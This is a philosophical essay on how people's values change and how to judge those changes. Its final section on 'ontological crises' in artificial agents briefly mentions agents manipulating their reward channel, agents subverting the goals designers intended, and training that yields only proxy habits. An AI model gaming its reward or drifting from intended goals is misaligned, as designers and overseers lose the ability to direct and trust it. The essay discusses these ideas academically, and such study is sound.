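Busseri and Harris (2020) defend a finding that seems to contradict the end of history illusion. In a sample of American adults followed over time, most people either predicted their later life satisfaction accurately or overestimated how much it would change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson had replied that this analysis looked at average trends and not at differences between individuals. Busseri and Harris trace the disagreement to two ways of measuring change. Suppose two people expect their life satisfaction to stay the same, but one person's rises by 2 points and the other's falls by 2. The average change is 0 if direction counts, so their forecasts were right on average,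 but it is 2 if only size counts, so both people underestimated how much they would change.

Life satisfaction is not a value either, but values can also change a great deal in individuals without changing on average. Half of a group of friends might become much more devoted to their work in their thirties and half much less, leaving the average the same. Dana could learn from such a group that she will probably change more than she expects, but not in which direction.

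It would be useful to know how far a person's values are likely to change. Effie, the 20-year-old considering the army, thought waiting until 30 was worth 6.6, because she expected enlisting to be worth either 8.2 or 1.8 to her by then. If she had expected it to be worth either 6 or 4, waiting would have seemed worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. So a person who underestimates how much she will learn about her values will put too little effort into keeping her options open. Parfit's nobleman could make nearly the opposite mistake. If he underestimated the chance that the manor house would corrupt him, he might go there when he ought to give the land away at once. Whether a person who expects her values to change should wait or sign a binding document depends on whether she would trust the change.

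None of these studies followed people through a change in their values and compared it with what they had predicted. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* does deal with values, and notes that perceived change can differ substantially from actual change but still influences what people do. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that people's confidence in the stability of their values is a poor guide to whether they will change. It gives much weaker support to any estimate of how far those values will move.

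### Which changes seem to make a new person

Psychologists have also studied which changes people think would stop them being themselves. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked 292 people to imagine changes in 40 of their own characteristics. They answered on a scale from 0, meaning that they would really be themselves after the change, to 100, meaning that they would not be themselves at all. When the change had no stated direction, the average ratings were:

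| Type of characteristic | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Morality | 63 |
| Personality | 48 |
| Preferences | 37 |
| Experiences | 31 |
| Memories | 26 |

Other participants imagined the same characteristics improving or getting worse. Across all types, the average score was 27 for improvement and 50 for worsening. The difference was largest for morality and personality.

Expectations also mattered. In a second study, 299 people picked out characteristics they most expected to improve, stay the same or worsen. When they imagined a characteristic getting worse, the rating was about 72 if they had expected it to stay the same and 40 if they had expected it to worsen. In a third study with 310 people, the rating rose from 15 to 33 when a characteristic they wanted to improve stayed as it was. People seem to count some of the changes they hope for as part of who they are.

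*How Personal Theories of the Self Shape Beliefs about Personal Continuity*, a chapter by Molouki and three colleagues, adds that people find a change more disruptive if it affects a characteristic that they think causes many others. If Dana thinks that her friendships, her discipline and her self-respect all come from loving her work, losing that love will seem to her like losing most of herself. Another woman might care about her work just as much but see it as separate from the rest of her character, and the same loss would seem smaller to her.

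These findings are about people's judgments of imagined changes, so they cannot show who would really be a different person afterwards, or how people will feel when the change comes. They do suggest that foresight matters in a way the calculations leave out. If Dana expects her interest in work to fade, this may threaten her sense of herself much less than if it takes her by surprise. In the second study, 59 per cent of the moral characteristics people chose were ones they expected to stay the same, so the changes that would disturb people most are often ones they don't expect. Participants judged improvement by their present standards, and nobody asked them about changes they would dislike now but welcome afterwards, such as becoming boring.

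### Possibilities missing from the list

A survey can ask people only about changes that someone has thought of. Conditionalization, the usual rule for learning, does not cover awareness growth, in which a person conceives of possibilities she had never considered. It only redistributes probability among the possibilities she has already considered, so it cannot assign any to a new one.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which they derived from assumptions about how a rational agent's choices before and after the discovery should fit together. According to the rule, when a new possibility appears, a person should keep the ratios between her credences in the old ones. Suppose Dana thinks that, if she has a child, she will care about her work as much as now, somewhat less or much less. Then a friend says that after his daughter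 was born he cared about work as much as ever but wanted to do a completely different kind. Dana had never thought of this, and she decides to give it a credence of 0.2. She multiplies each of her old credences by 0.8:

| As a mother, Dana will | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Care about her work as much as now | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Care somewhat less | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Care much less | 0.3 | 0.24 |
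| Want a different kind of work | not considered | 0.20 |

The ratios are still 2 to 5 to 3. The rule is "reverse" because ordinary learning would undo it. If Dana later ruled out the friend's possibility, conditionalizing would take her back to where she started, since 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. In general:

P_before(A) = P_after(A, given that one of the old possibilities is true)

Sometimes the new idea only divides an old possibility. If Dana realises that she might care somewhat less about work with or without regret, she splits the 0.5 probability of caring somewhat less between those two cases and leaves her other probabilities unchanged.

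The rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility should get, so the 0.2 is Dana's own judgment. Karni and Vierø also assume that the person's attitudes to the old outcomes, including gambles among them, stay the same as her awareness grows. This assumption is reasonable for an investor who hears of a new kind of bond, but doubtful for Dana, because a discovery that changes her values changes her attitudes to outcomes she already knew about.

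The rule has counterexamples even as a rule about belief. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson gave two in 2021. In the first, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He hadn't thought of this, and it should make him less confident of an affair relative to friendship, although he had already considered both.

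Some invented numbers show why the ratio moves. Before that evening, his credence was 0.1 in an affair and 0.9 in friendship. He gave a secret visit a probability of 0.5 if they were having an affair but only 0.01 if they were friends, because he could think of no reason for friends to meet secretly. After seeing the visit, he compared 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 with 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and an affair seemed more than five times as likely as friendship. Once he thought of the party, he might have raised the probability of a secret visit between friends to 0.1. The comparison would then be 0.05 with 0.09, making friendship nearly twice as likely as an affair. Under reverse Bayesianism, an affair would have stayed more than five times as likely.

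In the second example, someone choosing whether to see a film knows it will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She then realises that, because she speaks both languages badly, her enjoyment will depend on how difficult the dialogue is. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy dialogue, which she associates with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. The new idea only divided possibilities she had already considered, but it changed how likely she thought a thriller was relative to a comedy.

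A defender could say that these people also reconsidered old evidence, and that the rule applies only to growth in awareness by itself. That would save the rule but leave it applying to few real cases, because people often notice a new possibility and its bearing on their evidence at the same moment. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule holds only under its advocates' assumptions and is not a general requirement of rationality.

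Dana's evidence can be upset in the same way. She gave equal credence to having the prospects of parents in general and those of the happier group, because she loves looking after her niece. Now it occurs to her for the first time that the part she enjoys may be handing her niece back at six o'clock. No parent has told her anything new, but her enjoyment is no longer much evidence that she belongs with the happier parents. If her credence in that falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected utility of having a child falls from 1.05 to 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.06, and she should stay childless.

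Villiger mentions that Steele and Stefánsson, like Bykvist, treat the problem of transformative experience as an instance of this wider one. On this account, Dana can be in difficulty even with excellent statistics, because they cover only outcomes somebody has already thought of.

The account fits some cases better than others. Somebody who has never tasted durian can already list "I will love it" and "I will hate it" as possible outcomes, and tasting it mostly teaches her what the taste is like. Callard's students came to value philosophy but had not heard of it before university, so they could not have listed that outcome. Parenthood resembles both cases. Dana can list loving her child, since everyone has heard that parents do, but she may also come to care about something that no parent has mentioned to her.

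Fine-graining avoids only part of the problem, because a utility function assigns numbers only to the outcomes on a list. If Dana later becomes aware of new outcomes, none of the functions she considered will assign them a value.

### Something she has not thought of

Dana might prepare for surprises by adding "something I have not thought of" to her list and giving it some credence. Philosophers of science call this a catch-all hypothesis and associate the proposal with Abner Shimony. They use it when a scientist suspects that the true theory is not among those she is testing. When Dana does think of something new, she can give it some of the catch-all's credence and leave her other credences alone, unless the new idea also bears on her evidence.

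She can estimate the size of the reserve from how often people have been surprised. I. J. Good, whose theorem shows why free information is usually worth having, published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

Chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

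Suppose Dana asks 50 parents which change in their priorities surprised them most, and six each give an answer that nobody else gives. The chance that the next parent will name a change that none of the 50 named is about 6/50 = 0.12. This estimate depends on the next parent being like the first 50. It also covers only changes that people can put into words, and Dana could have thought of some of the new ones herself. Still, it gives her a reason to choose a probability near 0.12 instead of 0 or 0.5.

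She also needs a utility for the reserve, and this is harder. Let u be the value to Dana of having a child if it changes her in some way she has not thought of. Going back to her half-and-half credences, which made having a child worth 1.05:

Expected utility of having a child = 0.88 × 1.05 + 0.12 × u = 0.924 + 0.12u

If staying childless is worth 0, she should have the child as long as u is above −7.7. The values she already took seriously ran from −12 to 10, so she has no good reason to think that u must be on one side of −7.7. She might set u at 1.05, reasoning that an unknown change is no more likely to be good than the known ones. But then the total is still 1.05, as it was before she added the unknown change. She would also have to put a value on the surprises that a childless life may bring.

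The probability of a surprise is easier to estimate than its utility because a person can count surprises without describing them. She can notice that one parent in eight was surprised, but that frequency doesn't show how good or bad the next surprise will be. A mistake about the utility can also matter more, because a credence can be wrong by at most 1, while there is no such limit on u. If Dana reduced the reserve to 0.01, having a child would still be the worse option if u were below about −104, and Paul's vampire example suggests that some changes might be that bad by a person's present values.

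Dana could ask the six surprised parents how much their surprises were worth to them, and use the average for u. That is probably the best evidence she can get. But if a surprise changed what a parent cared about, that parent would score it by the new values.

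## How to tell better values from merely different ones

Even if Dana could forecast exactly what she would value as a mother, she would still not know whether those values were better than her current ones. Many people would judge by how she feels afterwards. If she has a child, she will almost certainly be glad she did, but her gladness may not show that she chose well.

### Being glad afterwards

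Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. Nobody would object to that reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason in the same way. She knows she would love the child and would not wish she had waited, yet she should wait.

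Some failures of this reasoning are easy to explain. If a drug led someone to make terrible choices and be happy with them, her gladness would be unreasonable. If an explorer knows that a trip will give her misleading evidence of a great discovery, her later gladness will rest on a mistake. But the young mother has not been drugged or misled. She may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved another child just as much, and still prefer things as they are. Harman considers this preference entirely reasonable.

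Harman's explanation is that what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves. The woman's preference is reasonable at thirty because she loves a particular child, but it would be unreasonable at fourteen, when she has no such child to love. Harman therefore rejects desire reflection, even in a version that covers only people who do not expect to know less or judge worse later. The corresponding rule for beliefs may still hold, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which does not change when somebody falls in love, whereas preferences do not always aim at what is best.

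The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love the child she had in her twenties. Harman still thinks that having a baby now would be unreasonable, however glad she would be, because her life would go so much better if she waited. People should not pick the option that would make them gladder, either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just managing and whose whole family would be considerably worse off if she had a fifth child. She would be intensely glad of the fifth child but only mildly glad to have been prudent, because people don't feel as strongly about prudence as they do about those they love.

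Harman's most disputed example is a baby whose deafness his parents could cure. If they leave him deaf, they will love the man he becomes and will not wish him different. Some deaf people cite preferences like these to argue that nobody should cure deafness in babies. Harman replies that one can value deaf people as they are and still cure a baby, whose character deafness has not yet shaped. This reply works even if being deaf is no worse than hearing. But to conclude that the parents should choose the cure, she has to assume that being deaf is worse, which the people she is answering deny.

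Future gladness can still be evidence that a choice is better. Harman, for example, would be glad she had worked on her paper because working was the better choice. But gladness isn't evidence if a person would be glad only because she had come to love somebody, or because she could no longer identify with the person she would otherwise have been. Dana would probably be glad for both of these reasons, so her future gladness gives her very little evidence about whether a mother's values are better than her own.

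Pettigrew gives a starker version of the young mother's choice. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus will have gone and so will the risk. She much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will come to prefer that child to any other, including the healthy child she could have had, who would have been a different person. With invented numbers:

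| | Conceiving now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Deborah now | 2 | 9 |
| Deborah later, if she conceives now | 10 | 4 |
| Deborah later, if she waits | 1 | 10 |

Deborah will be glad whatever she does. Pettigrew thinks that people who reason from this gladness make two mistakes. They leave out the first row, and they compare the wrong numbers in the others. Someone who asks whether Deborah would be glad to have conceived now is comparing the 10 in the second row with the 4 beside it, which belongs to a life she would never lead. She should compare that 10 with the 10 in the third row, since these are the values she would give to each life while living it. They are equal, so she should follow her present preference and wait.

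The two comparisons can favor different choices. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. On the first, a pill makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and he gets the sorbet. On the second, a pill makes him hate both desserts, but the ice cream slightly less than the sorbet, and he gets the ice cream. He would be glad he got his dessert rather than the other one only on the second menu, but he should obviously choose the first. Pettigrew concludes that reasoning from gladness is always mistaken, even about how to spend an evening. Harman can accept the cafeteria case and still say that gladness is usually a useful clue, since it can be evidence about which choice is better without being part of the calculation.

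Regret is no more reliable, because people can regret something that improved them. Pettigrew's character Cheragh has in mind a novel that would meet her present literary standards. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. But writing it would make her a better judge of novels, with higher standards, so she would then find the book poor and wish she hadn't written it.

### When a choice changes the judge

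Governments face the same difficulty when they try to influence people for their own good. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for steering people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options, such as by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. They hold that a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would be better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that this means what a person would say after the nudge if she had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no biases.

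Pettigrew then supposes that the government nudges a man who would rather stay childless into adopting. The man bonds with his child and is glad he adopted. The nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the values he judges it by. Giving him more evidence or removing his biases would not change his judgment, because he is not confused about anything.

Pettigrew takes this objection from Paul and Sunstein himself. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the criterion gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, since people might be happy with either choice. They think welfare considerations may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives are comparable. Sunstein also grants, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, that a nudge can change people's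 existing preferences, so that they end up grateful for something they did not want.

The obvious repair is to ask people both before and after. The childless man would have refused beforehand, so the nudge would fail. But approval at both times is not enough either. Pettigrew describes another man whose values would change as follows if he adopted:

| | Staying childless | Adopting |
|---|---|---|
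| Before | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

If he stays childless, he keeps the values in the first row. He prefers adopting both before and after he does it, yet by adopting he would exchange a life he values at 120 for one he values at 12. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay childless and live with a slight regret.

Pettigrew's own test is that a nudge is legitimate only if the person's aggregate utilities, which average the values of all his selves, favour it both before and after. Suppose that the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight:

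Aggregate utility of adopting = 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99

Staying childless is worth 120, so the nudge fails, as it should. But the man who wanted to stay childless comes out differently. In Pettigrew's figures, he now values childlessness at 12 and adopting at 8, and as a father he would value adopting at 128:

Aggregate utility of adopting = 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38

This is well above 12, and adopting would still score higher if he repeated the calculation as a father. So the nudge that caused a problem for the original test passes the new one, and it would fail only if the man gave his present self more than about 97 per cent of the weight. Pettigrew accepts this result. His test may be a good one for deciding whose wishes to respect, but a new value, even a bad one, can pass it simply by being held intensely.

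Pettigrew sees this danger. Suppose a woman lives in an oppressive society that she values at 2. She could work to reform it, raising its value to her to 4, or she could learn to love it as it is and value it at 10. If she averages three selves equally, and only the last of them has changed, learning to love oppression is worth (2 + 2 + 10) / 3 = 4.67, more than the 4 she would get from reform. Pettigrew calls such conclusions monstrous and proposes giving no weight to selves whose values are morally abhorrent. That is sensible, but somebody has to judge those values abhorrent before the averaging starts, and Dana was hoping for help with that kind of judgment.

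### Tests of the change itself

Requiring approval from both selves also rules out too much. The young believer in serfdom would refuse to spend a year among the peasants, so the change that would most clearly improve him could never be approved. The requirement protects people from changes that only the changed person would welcome, but it does so by letting every earlier self, however narrow-minded, veto them.

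People might appeal instead to their preferences about their own preferences. Giang, who wanted to value seriousness a little less, could call his new taste for jokes an improvement because he had wanted to acquire it. But these second-order preferences may change along with the rest. Suppose a careful man takes up gambling and is at first ashamed of how much he likes it. A year later he despises cautious people and is proud of taking risks. He now approves of his love of gambling, but only because gambling changed what he approves of. Going by the second-order preferences he had before he started gives the right answer in his case, but the same method gives the wrong answer for a girl who wishes she were less curious because her family has taught her that curiosity is a sin. By her earlier preferences, a change that dulled her mind would count as an improvement.

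The way a change comes about may matter more than who approves of it. Values that a person acquires by responding to evidence seem better than values that a drug gives her. This explains what is wrong with Harman's drug and her misled explorer. It also explains why the believer in serfdom would be worth listening to if he changed his mind because a year in a village showed him how serfs live. It does not explain parental love. A mother's preference for her own child is not based on evidence that this child is better than others, yet her love is not a malfunction. Evidence can also fail to settle which values are better. Franklin, who would drift from favouring health charities to favouring educational ones, could know everything about both and reasonably support either.

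Pettigrew discusses a criterion for autonomy that many liberals use and that he traces to Gerald Dworkin. On this view, nobody chooses all their own ends, and a person is autonomous if she endorses her ends when she reflects on them and on how she came to have them. This criterion works for a man who despises foreigners and then discovers that his newspaper invented the stories that caused his contempt. If it does not survive the discovery, he has good reason to think he is better off without it. But love for a child is the sort of value that survives knowing its cause, whatever that cause was. The man whom the government nudged into adopting can know exactly what it did and still endorse his love for his child, and so could a woman who took a pill that made her a devoted mother.

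Pettigrew concludes that the nudge does not violate the man's autonomy in Dworkin's sense. He still thinks the nudge would be wrong if the man had not yet decided how much weight to give his later self and would have decided in favour of staying childless, because a government should not shape its citizens' ends, just as it should not put party propaganda into schools. This seems right, but it is an objection to governments having such power, and it would apply even if the new ends were better.

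A cautious person might ask whether she could go back. Ullmann-Margalit's couple, who live together before deciding whether to marry, can part fairly easily, and if neither wants to after a year, they have learned something. The trial works because they judge the year by roughly the standards they began with. A trial would not have helped the nobleman, because once he had grown comfortable he no longer wanted to return to his ideals, though he could still have done so by giving away the land. Being able to go back limits the harm of a bad change only if the person who has changed can still recognise it as bad. Irreversible changes can also be good, as learning to read plainly is.

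Suppose that a pill gave Dana a mother's values for a year and then wore off, so that her old values returned automatically. She would remember the year and could compare the two sets of values. This would be better than asking only the mother. But she might remember her devotion as people remember an old infatuation, accurately and with no sense of why it had mattered.

### What a fully informed self would want

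Dana seems to need a judge who can appreciate both lives at once. Several philosophers have defined a person's good in roughly this way, as what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. Peter Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. If he knew this, he would want himself to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

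Lonnie needs only facts because he already wants to feel better, but Dana would also need to know what the two lives are like. David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised this problem for full-information accounts in the mid-1990s, and Villiger lists both among the writers who discussed transformative experiences before Paul. If Sobel is right that experience can make a person appreciate facts they already knew, reports cannot replace it, and Dana would be fully informed only if she had lived both lives.

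No single self could do this. Someone who remembers being a mother cannot experience what it is like to be a contented childless woman, because part of that experience is never having had a child. Even if Dana lived each life, forgot it, and recalled all of them together at the end, she would have to recall them with a particular character. Rosati objected that what a person can appreciate depends on what she is like. An ambitious, restless woman might see the point of a career and be bored by her memories of the nursery, while a patient one might find her memories of the office absurd. If the judge has both characters, it is hard to say what she would want, or why Dana should defer to someone so unlike herself.

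The order of the experiences may matter too. One fully informed Dana might have been a mother first, and missed her child throughout the childless life that followed. Another might have lived the childless life first, and then felt motherhood mainly as a loss of freedom. Although both have had the same two lives, the first might value having a child at 12 and staying childless at 2, while the second might value them at 4 and 10. These are the numbers that Dana started with. Averaging over all the possible orders would give a single answer, but ten lives can come in more than 3.6 million orders, and someone would have to explain why each should count equally.

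The judge must also reason without mistakes, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a case Pettigrew discusses, a worker pays £140 a month into his pension, and a nudge would raise this to £200. He objects because he cares far less about his retired self than about his present self. His idealised self would lack this attitude and approve of the nudge if the attitude is an irrational bias, but would keep it and object if it is reasonable. Pettigrew thinks that if the worker and the government know all the arguments and still disagree, the government should respect the worker's own view of rationality.

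The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that they may lead to different values. If only her own attitudes can make one of these ways right, she cannot discover which to trust by idealising herself further, and at some point she has to decide. An objectivist would answer that the right way is whichever one leads to the correct values, but a person who could recognise that way would hardly need an idealised self's advice.

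These accounts can still settle some questions. If the young believer in serfdom would abandon that belief no matter which lives he sampled, in what order, or which plausible view of good reasoning he followed, he would have much better evidence against serfdom than one year in one village could give him. In Dana's case, different routes would probably lead to different answers.

### Approving of a process

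Dana might give up on judging the values she ends up with and instead approve of the process that changes them, as students do when they go to university hoping to have their minds changed. Whether she can approve of the process without approving of the resulting values depends on why she approves of it.

Some people value a process for its own sake. A voter can accept that an election was fair and still think the winner will be a disaster. Similarly, Dana could prefer years of looking after a child to taking the pill because devotion that grew out of her own care would be more fully hers, even if she doesn't think this devotion would be better than what she cares about now.

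Others trust a process because they think it usually leads to good values, much as they trust a thermometer, so a shocking result counts against the process. Suppose a student is 90 per cent confident that a seminar consists of honest argument and 10 per cent confident that the teacher is a manipulator. She thinks honest argument would lead someone like her to despise her parents in one case in a hundred, and manipulation would do so in one case in five. Her sister, who is very like her, attends first and comes home despising their parents. The probability of honest argument producing this result is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability of manipulation producing it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The student should now be about 69 per cent confident that the teacher is a manipulator, and she has good reason to stay away.

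So she approved of what the seminar might produce only within limits, which she drew from the values she had at the time. The believer in serfdom would draw his limits in the wrong place, because he would treat any sympathy for the peasants as a sign of manipulation. He would do better to find out whether students are allowed to disagree with the teacher, read the other side and leave when they like. He can check this without first deciding whether serfdom is right. If the seminar passes, he will know that it is honest, but he will still need some independent view of which values are better to tell whether honest argument usually leads to them.

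## Artificial agents whose discoveries unsettle their goals

An artificial agent can discover that the thing its goal refers to does not exist. Its utility function then no longer ranks the outcomes it has to choose between, even if the agent reasoned without error and nobody tampered with the function. This differs from the case of a student in a seminar, which might change what she thinks of her parents but not whether they exist.

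*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem that arises when an agent's goal is defined in terms of one ontology and the agent adopts another. An ontology here is the agent's model of its surroundings, including the things and states it recognises. In the paper's example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent has learned classical physics, in which temperature depends on how atoms move, so its designers define the goal in terms of moving atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new model may not include them at all. The utility function still needs a list of moving atoms, which the new model doesn't supply.

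Preserving its goals does not protect an agent from discoveries that unsettle them, because its utility function can stay exactly the same and still fail to return a value.

De Blanc considers defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's own inputs. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for a general-purpose agent, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive in a reward channel, and it will still have that channel whatever it learns about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and the reward is only a proxy for that. The agent might find a way to manipulate the reward, as the chess program could by scoring every situation as a 1. A person who cared only about feeling satisfied would also be safe from ontological crises, but she would have no reason to prefer a good life to a drug that made her feel equally satisfied.

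### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc's main example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four places. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to go past an end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. Most people would say that it should still go to the right end, although its utility function is defined only for the original four places.

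The method for translating the goal works like this:

1. Write each model as a set of probabilities, covering where each move leads and what the agent sees in each place.
2. Choose a translation from each place in the new corridor to places in the old one. It can be uncertain, such as an even chance of two places. Choose another translation in the opposite direction.
3. Use each model to imitate the other. For example, translate a place in the new corridor into the old one, work out there what a move to the right would do, translate the result back, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.
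4. Adjust both translations to make the total mismatch as small as possible, including any mismatch in what the agent would see.
5. Give each new place the utilities of the old places it translates into, weighted by their probabilities.

If φ(o | s) is the probability of old place o in the translation of new place s, the last step is:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

De Blanc measures mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when one probability distribution matches another exactly and rises as the match gets worse. The result depends only on how the models behave, not on the names of the places. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. Different runs gave different answers, and the table shows the best of ten. The last column adds an invented goal, under which each place is worth 1 more than the place to its left.

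| Place in the new corridor | Old place it translates into | Goal: stand at the right end | Invented goal: get as far right as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For the original goal, the answer is the intuitive one, since only the right end has any value. The invented goal causes more trouble. Suppose the agent is in the second place and each step reduces its utility by 0.7. In the old corridor, it should have gone to the right end, because it would have gained 2 by moving from a place worth 1 to a place worth 3, and lost only 1.4 for the two steps. In the new corridor, the right end is three steps away, so the agent would lose 2.1 to gain the same 2 and should stay where it is. But its designers could just as well have meant that each extra place is worth 1 more, however long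 the corridor. The right end would then be worth 4, and the agent should go. Both readings agree with the old goal about every place in the old corridor, so the old goal gives no basis for choosing between them.

The translation is also less accurate than it looks. Suppose the agent moves right from the middle of the new corridor to the fourth place. If it used the old model to predict the result, it would give the fourth place a probability of only 0.36 and the right end about 0.5. De Blanc observes that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the two ends, but the middle place comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28, because the four-place corridor has no corresponding place.

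De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, needs too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. It also translates every new state into some mixture of old ones, however flawed the old model was, so somebody would have to decide how bad the best match can be before the agent should stop relying on it. The corridor example doesn't show this problem because its two models are so alike. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (Bayesian Investor, 2018) argues that descriptions of such crises typically use examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve them.

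### Whether people have such crises

De Blanc suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values, so that designers could copy the method. Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubts that people have such a method. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its utility function refers to the coins, sofas and pets in its model of the world. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function, designed for a list of objects, receives a list of particles, and the robot crashes.

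People's everyday models resemble the robot's. According to Dai, these models divide the world into oneself, other people and inanimate matter, and represent pain as a label attached to a person. Physics contains no such labels. But one commenter on Dai's post points out that learning that apples are made of atoms does not make them hard to eat. Dai's explanation is that people keep their old model, and their values with it, and add rules for consulting physics when they need it.

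Dai calls this "rather clever", but thinks it would fail if people could copy or merge their minds. For example, a woman who believes in one vote per person would have to decide how many votes to give a man who has made a thousand copies of himself. Her old model didn't need to specify whether copies were one person or many.

Dai thinks such problems may have no solution, because evolution put human values together haphazardly and most people would reject a translation of their values that seemed arbitrary. A commenter replies that the trouble is more likely to be too many translations than too few. The corridor example supports this, since both readings of the invented goal were reasonable. But Dai could accept that and still be dissatisfied, because a person who has to choose at random between equally good translations has not found out what she values.

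LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai disagrees, because a world without gods contains the same people and objects, so the believer's new model is just her old one with the number of gods set to zero. This seems to underestimate the change for someone whose basic desire was to obey God. A commenter points out that if pleasing God outweighed everything else, a person would hardly ever have used her other preferences, but after losing her faith she would have to rely on them for every decision. So a small change in a model can cause a severe crisis if it removes the one thing the person's goals were about.

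### Whether more capable agents would have more of them

*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark 2014) argues that there is a tension between learning and goal preservation. An agent with almost any goal has reason to improve its model of the world, and Omohundro argues that it also has reason to keep its goal. But a better model may reveal that the goal was misguided, meaningless or undefined. Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing, but then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and discovers that they have no souls. Tegmark thinks the same might happen with any goal based on present knowledge, including the goal of making human life as meaningful as possible.

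Tegmark adds that people often change their goals as they grow up and learn, and he sees no evidence that this stops above a certain level of intelligence. Critics of this kind of argument note that quantum mechanics overturns a physics student's picture of matter more thoroughly than almost anything else she could learn, but rarely changes her taste in art or makes her give up sex. Someone could answer that the course did not make her much more intelligent, and that a far more intelligent mind would change its goals. But then the increase in intelligence might change the goals directly, and the new picture of the world, which was the original explanation, may have little to do with it. The examples of the students and the believer suggest that the size of a discovery matters less than whether the agent's goals depend on what it overturns.

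Even the AI in Tegmark's example might not abandon its goal. Suppose that after all its research it still gives a credence of 0.0001 to the existence of souls. It can build a church, which it expects would save 100 souls if there are any, or a hospital, which would save none. By its original utility function:

Expected utility of the church = 0.0001 × 100 + 0.9999 × 0 = 0.01

Expected utility of the hospital = 0

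So the agent still builds the church. Its goal is stable, and it now spends all its resources on a possibility it considers almost certainly false. This counters the claim that the agent must change its goal, but it would not reassure anyone who wanted the agent to be useful.

Tegmark also argues that an agent which understood itself might subvert its goal, much as people use contraceptives even though evolution shaped them to have as many descendants as possible. A defender of goal preservation can reply that people never had the goal of spreading their genes. Evolution gave them a desire for sex, which they have kept. A well-designed agent could also put its final goal above its rules of thumb. The chess program Deep Blue, for example, assigned a high value to its queen but would sacrifice it to force checkmate. This reply works if the designers succeeded in giving the agent the goal they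 intended. Tegmark's analogy fits better if training gave the agent only habits that served that goal in familiar conditions. The agent would then be no more committed to the intended goal than people are to spreading their genes.

Tegmark concludes that only goals expressed in purely physical terms, such as maximising entropy, are certain to stay well defined, and that there is no reason to think any of these would be good for people. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks that even these goals could stop being well defined, because technical terms also depend on theories that may turn out to be false. For example, a nineteenth-century designer might have written a precise goal about the aether, the substance that physicists once believed carried light.

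These arguments challenge the framework that Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed for predicting what advanced AI would want. Besides the claim about useful intermediate goals, the framework includes the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defines this as the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent that changed its goals as it learned would not refute the thesis, because the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. The soul-saving AI challenges it more directly, because the example suggests that some goals stop making sense to an agent that knows enough.

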